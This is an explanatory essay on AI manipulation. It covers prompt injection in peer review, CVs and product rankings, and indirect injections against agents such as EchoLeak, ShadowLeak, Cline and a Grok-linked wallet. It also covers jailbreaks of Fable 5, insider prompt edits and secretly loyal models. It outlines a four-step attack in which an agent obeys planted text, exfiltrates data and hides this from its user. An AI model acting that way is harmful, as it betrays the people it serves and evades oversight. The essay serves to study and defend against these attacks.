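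A high score from one reviewer isn't enough to get a paper accepted. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,800 reviews from the 2026 edition of ICLR, a large AI conference. A detector had labelled 21% of them as AI-generated. Papers had about four reviews each, so if AI reviews were spread at random, 61% of papers would get at least one, but only 3% would get three or more. A hidden instruction would therefore usually reach at most two of a paper's reviewers. If it did tip the decision, the paper would take a place from another author's, since large conferences accept a limited share of papers.

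### How conferences responded

ICLR now treats it as collusion if a hidden instruction leads to a positive AI-written review. ICML, another large AI conference, forbids authors to use prompt injection and runs software to detect it. For its 2026 edition, ICML listed the practice among the abuses covered by "cascading desk rejections". (A desk rejection turns a paper away without a full review.)

ICML also used prompt injection to catch reviewers who broke its rules on LLM use. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any model that read it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by chance. Most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

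ICML's organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They caught 506, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Many of these reviewers had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers because of the broken agreements. The organisers admit that the method is easy to avoid and probably catches only the most careless reviewers.

Conference organisers used prompt injection, with a large, documented effect on who got a place at the conference. They could plant an instruction in every paper, whereas an author can plant one in only a few. This gave the organisers a great deal of power over others but not much private power, because the reviewers they caught had accepted the rule in advance, a person checked every case, and the organisers published what they had done.

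The method can still harm people who have broken no rule. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes its use by NeurIPS, a third large conference. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for NeurIPS, noticed a hidden instruction in a paper and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He changed his mind after finding another hidden instruction in a second paper.

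The new rules don't cover what Baumann and colleagues call "paper laundering". They had a model rewrite a paper in response to an AI-written review, without human supervision. In tests on 60 papers, this raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 and cost about $0.25 per paper. The rewritten papers contained no new experiments and mainly added cautious words, such as "may", and emphatic ones, such as "robust".

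Conferences generally allow authors to use AI for writing, so laundering doesn't necessarily break any rules, although authors remain responsible for anything the model makes up. The gain is small, and nobody has shown that it gets papers accepted. Some of it may come from clearer writing, which conferences would presumably welcome. Laundering seems to make papers more alike. On a standard measure, the abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to each other after rewriting.

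### Product rankings and the memory of assistants

When a shopper asks an AI system for a recommendation, it may read descriptions that the sellers wrote. Marketers call the effort to do well in such answers "generative engine optimisation", by analogy with search engine optimisation, and much of it may be harmless.

In a typical experiment on manipulating product rankings, such as those in *GEO-Bench* (2026), a model receives a shopper's request and a list of products and ranks them from best to worst. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) found that short additions to a product's description can raise its rank while still looking plausible to shoppers. In the 1,152 optimised attacks studied in *SCI-Defense* (2026), the promoted product reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without an attack.

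In 100 such rankings, the attacks would give the promoted products about 40 extra places in the top three, which would hurt competitors and perhaps shoppers. These are laboratory results, however, and a method that works on a list of descriptions alone may work less well on a shopping service that also considers prices and returns.

Shopping services can defend themselves by having a model rewrite every description before the ranking. *SCI-Defense* notes that this also alters the text of honest sellers and doesn't reveal who tried to cheat, so the service can't penalise them.

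Some businesses already target assistants directly. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites with a button that offers to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, a single click can influence the assistant's recommendations for months. The company gains customers at its competitors' expense, and the user may never learn why the assistant keeps mentioning the company.

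Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries that included health, finance and law. One company sold security products. All were real businesses, not criminals trying to steal data or money. Microsoft found the requests by examining links in email, so the count is a poor measure of how common the practice is across the web.

No one has measured what the companies gained. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. Users who think to check can look through what their assistant remembers and delete anything suspicious.

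### Who benefits, and for how long

Very few of the people in these cases seem to have had unusual skill. Zhang and colleagues found no technically sophisticated attacks in the CVs, and online videos teach applicants how to hide text. Many of the 18 papers contained the same sentences. Paper laundering costs less than a cup of coffee, and the companies that Microsoft found could install a free tool, which its makers advertise as a "growth hack".

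A trick this easy should benefit sellers more than job applicants or authors, because sellers can use it on every recommendation. That repeated use also makes a stronger attack worth paying for. A company could commission optimised texts like those in *SCI-Defense* and reuse them across thousands of listings. So far, though, the claim that firms gain more than individuals rests on this reasoning, not on sales records.

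The advantage shrinks as more applicants copy the tactic. Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 40 interviews, and an AI-written summary makes an applicant 50% more likely to be interviewed than a rival without one. The numbers are invented, but 50% is within the range Xu and colleagues found in their simulation.

| Applicants with an AI summary | Chance of an interview for each of them | Chance for each of the others |
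|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 57% | 38% |
| 50 | 48% | 32% |
| 90 | 41% | 28% |
| 100 | 40% | no others left |

The first person to use AI to write their summary gains 20 percentage points. Once 90 people use it, each of them is barely better off than if nobody did, but the ten who still write their own have lost 12 points. Product rankings should follow the same pattern.

Hidden text is likely to lose its value sooner than AI-written summaries, because institutions can detect it and have a clear reason to forbid it. An AI-written summary breaks no rule if the employer allows applicants to use AI. The employer could still correct the model's bias toward these summaries, which would remove the penalty for applicants without one. But once nearly every CV has one, the bias changes few decisions, so the employer has little reason to look for it.

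## Control over other people's AI agents

Indirect prompt injection is the clearest case of power over others among the ways to manipulate an AI system. A job applicant who hides text in a CV influences how an employer ranks one application. Someone who hides text where another person's agent will read it can do more, because the agent can send emails, spend money or delete files in that person's name.

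An attacker who misleads someone's AI agent can get something done in the victim's name while the victim is asking for something else. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the victim, because the agent already has the victim's permission to act. Most other ways of getting people to act against their interests need some cooperation from them, as when a con artist persuades his victim to hand over money.

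### From planted text to hidden result

An attack usually has four steps.

1. The attacker puts text where an agent is likely to read it, such as an email, a web page or the description of a bank transfer.
2. The victim asks the agent for something ordinary, and the agent collects the attacker's text along with everything else it needs.
3. The model treats the text as an instruction, and the agent uses the victim's permissions to carry it out.
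4. The agent answers the original request, and the victim sees a normal reply.

The attacker controls only the first step. If the victim never makes a suitable request, or the agent lacks the necessary permission, nothing happens.

The last step makes these attacks hard to notice. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may trigger a warning about an unfamiliar device, but a misled agent already has authorized access. OpenAI explains that data can leave in a background request, such as loading an image or previewing a link, even if the model mentions nothing sensitive in the chat. The planted text can also include an instruction not to mention the transfer.

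### Demonstrations by researchers

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and any file the employee can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot about some internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents and followed the instructions in it. Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted that address without the employee clicking on anything. The outsider had also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so at most the employee saw what looked like a broken image.

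The outsider was Aim Security, a security company that built the demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft completed the fix in May, and Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no use of the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, not to any victims.

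For about four months, Aim Security knew of an exploit that met most of the conditions for private power. Few others knew of the exploit, and it worked on a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024. Those businesses depended on the goodwill of a company that many of them had probably never heard of. Anyone else who found the flaw then could also have used it.

A second demonstration, ShadowLeak, was even harder for victims to detect. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search a user's Gmail account and the web to write a report. An email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research look for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker. OpenAI's servers sent the data, not the user's computer, so an employer's security software might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

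These attacks don't always work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that succeeded in half of the tests. In those tests, the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might help. A narrower request might not have triggered the attack.

An attack can also cost very little. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 with the planted text in the payment description. When the customer asks the bank's assistant to show recent transactions, the assistant delivers a personalised phishing message, which looks trustworthy because it appears inside the bank's own app. The customer would still have to fall for the message. Vissers and Van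 hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection against such attacks.

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams of researchers broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These demonstrations are good evidence that agents are vulnerable, but not that attackers are exploiting them.

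### Attacks that harmed people

The makers of Cline, an AI tool for programmers, used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports. In February 2026, somebody submitted a report whose title the bot took as an instruction. This eventually gave the attacker the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated the tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to their computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though some people may have downloaded the tool more than once.

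The attacker probably didn't need much skill. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had reported the flaw to Cline privately, received no answer, and published a detailed account on 9 February. The attack came about a week later, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced it to a bug report that copied Khan's work. The attacker remained anonymous and, as Willison notes, did nothing more dangerous than install OpenClaw.

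The Cline case comes close to private power in the full sense. One person changed what thousands of others received, without their consent and apparently without being held accountable. The victims had trusted software from a company whose bot read messages from strangers, but they had not asked an agent to do anything. The power lasted only eight hours, though, and the attacker seems to have gained little from it.

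The other case involved a wallet that Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, had automatically created for Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. According to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Grok's X account controlled it entirely. Anyone who could influence what Grok posted could therefore spend the money. In May 2026, an X user did so and took 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

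BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr recovered about 80% of the funds and that the rest was in dispute. The disputed share is $30,000 at the lower estimate of the amount taken. It is unclear who lost the money, since the wallet belonged to a chatbot, but the AI Incident Database lists holders of the token among those allegedly harmed. The attack was closer to direct injection, because the attacker wrote to Grok openly instead of hiding text in something Grok was reading for a user. The danger came from a second system that carried out commands in Grok's posts.

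People noticed both attacks quickly because one put an unwanted program on programmers' computers and the other emptied a wallet. An attack that copies emails is harder to notice because nothing goes missing. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous attacks, and the number of unnoticed ones is unknown.

### Muse and Dots

Manipulating a personal agent can do more harm because a single agent may have access to its user's email, calendar and money. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed it assuming attackers would sometimes mislead it. Each user's Muse runs on its own cloud computer, in a closed-off area without access to the user's real passwords. A monitoring layer called Sentinel checks everything the agent sends out.

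In a laboratory demonstration in November, the security firm NebuSec showed how an attacker could bypass all of these protections. If Muse opened a malicious web page, the page's owner could copy and alter the user's conversations and stored memories without the user seeing a request for approval. By exploiting another flaw, NebuSec took control of the whole cloud computer, including the stored passwords and Sentinel. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), NebuSec says the Muse team fixed every flaw before publication, but Meta has not confirmed this.

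KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) points out that NebuSec got into Muse through a flaw in the browser that the agent uses for tasks such as making PDFs. The attack was not really a prompt injection, because NebuSec didn't have to persuade the model of anything. But it did have to find and combine flaws in three pieces of software, which takes much more specialised skill than copying a bug report. Meta's design also confined NebuSec to one user's machine, so an attacker would have to lure each user's agent separately.

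OpenAI has taken a similar approach with Dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each Dot has its own computer, that users can set rules for it, and that a separate check runs before it acts. These precautions are sensible, but the document describes the design without reporting the results of an attack on it. The Muse demonstration is a reason to want such results, because Muse's design also looked well protected.

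### What a low success rate means at scale

The best-defended model in the Gray Swan contest, Claude Opus 4.5, followed 0.5% of the injections it received. If an attacker's text reached a hypothetical 100,000 agents, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of following it, about 500 would do so.

100,000 exposures × 0.005 = 500 successes

The provider could truthfully say that its agent resisted 99.5% of 100,000 attacks, and there would still be 500 victims. An attacker who needs only one victim has an even chance of success with about 140 attacks and a 95% chance with 600. If each attack cost €0.02, as in the Bunq test, all 100,000 would cost €2,000, or €4 per victim.

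But real attacks could succeed much more or much less often than those in the contest. A criminal would discard the failed drafts that lower the contest's average and send out only the best text. If that text worked half the time, as proven attacks in the contest could, it would succeed 50,000 times in the same 100,000 exposures.

Other differences favour the victim. The contest's organisers gave each text to an agent that had the tools to do what the attacker wanted. In real life, many planted texts never reach such an agent. The table follows 100,000 emails, and all its shares are invented except the contest rate in the last row.

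| Stage | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | | 100,000 |
| The spam filter lets the email in | 30% | 30,000 |
| An agent reads it | 20% | 6,000 |
| The agent has the necessary permission | 50% | 3,000 |
| The model follows the instruction | 0.5% | 15 |

The attacker now has 15 successes instead of 500. A well-tested text that works half the time would give the attacker 1,500. The contest provides evidence about only the last row, and the other rows depend on how people set up and use their agents.

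The calculation also assumes that the agents succeed or fail independently, but many of them run the same model and read the same text. As with employers that share a model, this doesn't change the average number fooled, but it makes an attack more likely to fool nearly all of the agents or none.

Large attacks are also easier to detect. Willison points out that OpenAI can watch its entire user base for new attack patterns, so a successful attack should not work for long, though its first victims will already have been harmed. If a provider notices one in every 1,000 failed attempts, an attacker whose text works 0.5% of the time will average about five successes before the first alarm, while one whose text works half the time will average about 1,000. Skill therefore matters more against a watchful provider, because a good text produces fewer failures to notice.

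Someone who attacks a single valuable target may never trigger an alert. A rival company seeking one firm's plans would need only a few emails, which would leave the provider with almost no evidence of the attack.

### Who uses these attacks

Most of the well-documented attacks come from researchers and security companies, who have good reason to publish what they find. Criminals have less reason to publish, but traces of their attacks have become common in 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which would let people use injections they couldn't write themselves.

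Criminals can also add a prompt injection to an older kind of fraud. On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed emails to financial controllers with fake invoices for around $88,000. The senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the targeted firms and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes text in these emails that was hidden from people and aimed at any agent that read them. Adding this text takes the fraudster almost no extra effort, and an employee may still pay the invoice if the agent ignores it.

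Marketers use a milder version when they plant requests that an assistant remember their company as a trusted source. The accounts of the incidents above don't name any government as the attacker, but that is weak evidence that governments avoid the method, because an intelligence service would want information more than money and would try hard not to be noticed.

Lack of access or money seems to stop few people from manipulating someone else's agent, since anyone can send an email, report a bug or transfer two cents. Skill is a larger obstacle when the target runs on a well-defended model, but the Cline attacker apparently overcame it by copying someone else's work. Outsiders often lack knowledge of the target, such as which agent a company uses and what the agent is allowed to do. People with inside knowledge, or enough money to buy the same product and practise on it, have an advantage.

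OpenAI says its monitors can catch people who develop prompt injections on its platform before they use them on anyone. This should work best against amateurs. A professional could practise on an open-weight model on a private computer, where no provider can watch, though the attack might then fail on the system it was meant for.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Filters that look for malicious text have the same difficulty as a person trying to spot a lie. OpenAI says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people. It therefore recommends treating an agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it caps the refunds.

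According to OpenAI, an attack on an agent needs a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email from a stranger. The sink is an ability that an attacker could misuse, such as sending data to a website. A defender can keep the two apart even without knowing whether an email is malicious. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's email might still summarise it, but would need the user's approval to send anything out.

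ChatGPT has a safeguard of this kind called Safe Url. When the agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation, the system either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action. OpenAI says that training alone defeats most of the attacks it knows of, so these interruptions are rare.

Having an agent ask for approval more often improves safety only if the user keeps reading the requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent asks ten times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user would approve harmless requests for nearly three years, on average, before seeing a malicious one, and would probably have stopped reading them by then.

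Stricter defences remove abilities. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off Deep Research and agent mode. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and, on personal accounts, disables its shopping agents and its connection to the user's finances. OpenAI says the setting makes data theft much less likely but does not rule it out. An injection can still make an answer wrong, because the setting limits what data leaves ChatGPT but does not stop it from reading injected instructions.

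Lockdown Mode makes an agent much less useful. It disables most of the features that distinguish an agent from a chatbot, so someone who bought an agent to book travel or handle invoices would lose what they paid for by turning it on. Milder restrictions also make agents less useful. Microsoft reportedly added ways to keep Copilot from using messages from outside the company in some situations. Reddy and Gujral think this restores an important boundary but admit that Copilot may then miss relevant information. A sales team gets nearly all its important emails from outside the company, so Copilot would miss most of the information relevant to that team.

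OpenAI presents Lockdown Mode as a setting for higher-risk users, and not every account has it. A large organisation can have an administrator decide which employees need it and which apps they may connect. An individual has to know the setting exists, understand why it matters and accept the loss of features. Lockdown Mode also doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other users have to rely on habits. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's recommendations include keeping the agent logged out where possible and giving it narrow instructions instead of telling it to deal with the whole inbox. People who are short of time, and so have most to gain from an agent, will find this advice hardest to follow.

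Some people can't protect themselves from a manipulated agent, because it belongs to somebody else. A patient whose clinic uses an assistant to read email can't control what the assistant is allowed to do after it opens a stranger's message. The programmers who installed Cline couldn't have changed the permissions of a bot that most of them probably didn't know about.

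## Exploit holders against providers, insiders and governments

Someone who misleads another person's agent usually affects a few users at a time, but the people who run or regulate an AI system can change what all its users get. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past some safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from every customer for nearly three weeks.

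### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, according to Masnick (2026) in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5* says that Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday night. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed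 it with the White House by phone, Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’*. Three days after the government acted, it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it had first told Anthropic.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

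On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government research. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

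### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter seen by Reuters that officials feared its models could end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report carried in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an administration official told Axios the alarm began when another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Amazon had in fact tested Fable 5, whose safeguards were meant to keep the public from using Mythos's abilities.

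The order addressed this fear poorly. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. A Canadian student therefore lost access on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. Lutnick also didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the bypass still working.

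Some people suspected political motives. An unnamed source told Axios that the White House was annoyed because Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, and officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Willison quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the dispute. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over limits the company wanted in its contract with the Defense Department.

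The White House instead presented the order as a response to Anthropic's refusal to fix a critical flaw, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which Anthropic disputes. The anonymous remarks don't prove that politics decided the matter, since officials can dislike a company and also worry about its product. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models when he withdrew the controls. His wording suggests that he thought the changes to the safeguards had reduced the danger.

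Whatever the motive, few people had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). *The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, criticised the government for acting on a third party's claim without notice or published criteria.

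### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic argues that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Kimi is made by a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, so if Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence officers could already have got everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model.

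Moussouris thinks Fable 5 was doing routine defensive work. A model must find a fault in code before it can repair it, and a careful programmer will also want a test that shows whether the repair worked. An attacker could use the same information, but a model that withheld it would be much less useful to people who defend software. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

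Around 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that Fable 5 was good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that taking it away hurt defenders while rivals were advancing quickly.

These opinions are less independent than they look. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer and chose Moussouris as its reviewer. According to Techzine, she had also been in an expert group that renegotiated an international agreement on export controls between 2013 and 2017 and won exemptions for defensive security work. Most of the signatories had presumably not read Amazon's report, so they were judging what AI models can do in general. But anyone with access to the weaker models and the same code could check Anthropic's central claim.

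A better argument for the government is that a narrow bypass proves the safeguards have a gap but doesn't show how large it is. Officials acted within a day of Amazon's call, when they couldn't yet know whether the technique would also unlock Mythos's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covered only what Amazon had obtained. This uncertainty could have justified a short pause for testing, but it is a weaker justification for more than two weeks of controls on a model that, according to Anthropic, never revealed those abilities.

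Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic has since blocked the technique almost completely, but its new classifier also stops more legitimate coding requests.

### Why this report had such a large effect

Other people had found jailbreaks for Fable 5 by the time Anthropic suspended it. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, had 11 working ones, according to its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026). It had 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, but the suspension cut short its testing of Fable 5. 0DIN blames the government's order on a viral jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker. Amazon's report is a much more likely cause, given Anthropic's account and the press reports about Amazon's calls.

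More serious findings about other models had smaller consequences. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

| Finding | Who had it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
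| Narrow bypass of Fable 5 | Amazon | Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone for nearly three weeks |
| 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 | 0DIN | No known government action |
| Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI made changes that the institute couldn't verify |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak was the least alarming of the three, so severity doesn't explain this pattern. The model was more capable than GPT-5.5, which may have made officials more nervous, and the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. But Amazon's chief executive can also phone the White House, which very few exploit holders can do. A student who found the same bypass could have reported it to Anthropic or posted it online, and neither would normally lead to export controls the next day.

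These events don't show that Amazon's researchers had power over hundreds of millions of people. The researchers started the chain of events, but the government chose the response. None of the accounts shows that Amazon asked for the models to be withdrawn, and its own cloud service also lost access to them.

That would change if the government responded to every jailbreak in the same way. The first person to report one could then choose when to shut down a competitor's product, and 0DIN alone would have had 11 opportunities with Fable 5. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading providers. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with several other companies. Without agreed criteria, a reporter's influence depends on whether officials will listen to them.

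### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In June, Pliny published screenshots of Fable 5's answers and what he said were its internal instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. In the company's view, a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, and that this is possible with nearly all language models.

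In July, Pliny said he was withholding a universal jailbreak. There is no confirmed sign that his statement led to an attack, a fix or a government order. It also seems impossible to tell from public information whether the jailbreak worked.

If the technique did work, Pliny was in the position of Pettit's kindly master, because everyone else had to rely on his restraint. Withholding a dangerous technique is still better than posting it.

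A secret jailbreak is hard to turn into influence, though. People can dismiss a claim made without evidence, and a demonstration may let the provider find the technique in its records and block it. Pliny could have published a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code computed from its text. If he later released the prompt, anyone could have checked that he already had it in July, but the fingerprint wouldn't have shown that the prompt worked. A trusted tester could have confirmed that, but Pliny would have had to share the prompt with them. A jailbreak is therefore more useful to someone who wants to exploit it quietly than to someone who wants public influence.

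### What providers can do about exploit holders

Providers have several advantages over people who attack their models. They can record what users type, close accounts and take legal action against people who break their terms. They also control the system, so a single repair can end an exploit for everyone who uses it.

Anthropic strengthened one of these powers when it launched Fable 5. Large companies could previously negotiate agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data, but for Fable 5 it insisted on keeping all customers' data for 30 days. It says it needs the records to study jailbreaks and stop attacks. According to Masnick, the policy drove away some large companies that didn't want their data or code stored elsewhere. Customers who stayed gave up some privacy because other people might misuse the model.

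These powers work best against jailbreakers, who need an account to reach a closed model. Someone who plants instructions for another person's agent doesn't need one. The provider's records will show which user's agent followed the instructions, but perhaps not who wrote them, and closing that user's account would punish the victim. Legal action requires identifying the attacker, and the person who attacked Cline stayed anonymous.

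Fixing the vulnerability is more dependable because the provider doesn't have to identify anyone. Anthropic trained, tested and released its new classifier in less than three weeks, although it had an unusually strong incentive to hurry. After a fix, the exploit holder has to find another technique, while the provider keeps the improvement.

Providers can also use their control in ways unrelated to attackers. Anthropic removed Fable 5 from everybody within hours and later brought it back with a stricter classifier, and no user could keep the old version. Customers have some protection because they have contracts and can take their business to a competitor if the provider treats them badly. People who never chose the provider, such as job applicants whose prospective employer uses its model, have less protection. They may not know that an update changed how the system judged them.

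### Changes made from inside

An employee with the right access can change a model's behaviour without having to trick it. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the edit broke its internal policies and bypassed its normal review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

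An outsider would have found it very difficult to do the same, because an injection has to reach a particular agent and then get past its safeguards. The xAI employee's text went straight into the system prompt and applied to everyone who talked to Grok on X. Because the change affected so many people, it was also easy to discover. Users noticed Grok's strange replies within hours, and xAI reversed the change. The company didn't publicly name the person responsible, so the public can't tell whether anyone was held accountable.

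A more careful insider would try to make a change that users wouldn't notice. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve its official purpose but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. An insider could build the loyalty into the model during training, so reading the system prompt wouldn't reveal it. The model might behave normally for years until an opportunity arose.

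They argue that people who stage coups have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems take over enough of that work, whoever secretly controls the systems could seize power with far fewer accomplices. AI systems that help train their successors could also pass on their loyalty to that person, so a single act of tampering might spread widely.

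This argument is about what could happen, and the Grok edit is weak evidence for it because changing a few lines of a prompt is much easier than training a model to conceal a preference through years of tests. Insiders also face checks that outsiders don't, including colleagues who may notice unusual work. But those checks depend on the insider's position, since a chief executive may be able to appoint the three people whose approval a junior engineer might need for a change.

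Outsiders can sometimes gain the same access as insiders. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that these accounts gave the researchers access to the company's internal code. To prove this without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to propose a change to OpenAI's main code repository.

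The researchers got in through flaws in ordinary software, not by jailbreaking a model, and they proposed a change rather than making one. But conventional hacking could give some of an insider's access to an outsider who has no loyalty to the provider and no job there to lose. A provider whose model resists every jailbreak is still vulnerable to anyone who can alter the model or its instructions.

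### How the holders compare

States can order providers to act, as the Fable 5 suspension shows. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI then released the model more widely in July.

A state can restrict access to AI systems only through providers it has authority over. The controls kept customers from using Fable 5, but determined attackers could still use comparable tools. In a later post, Luta Security argued that attackers kept working throughout the suspension because they still had open models, foreign models and other leading American models.

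| Holder | Reach | Duration | Secrecy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
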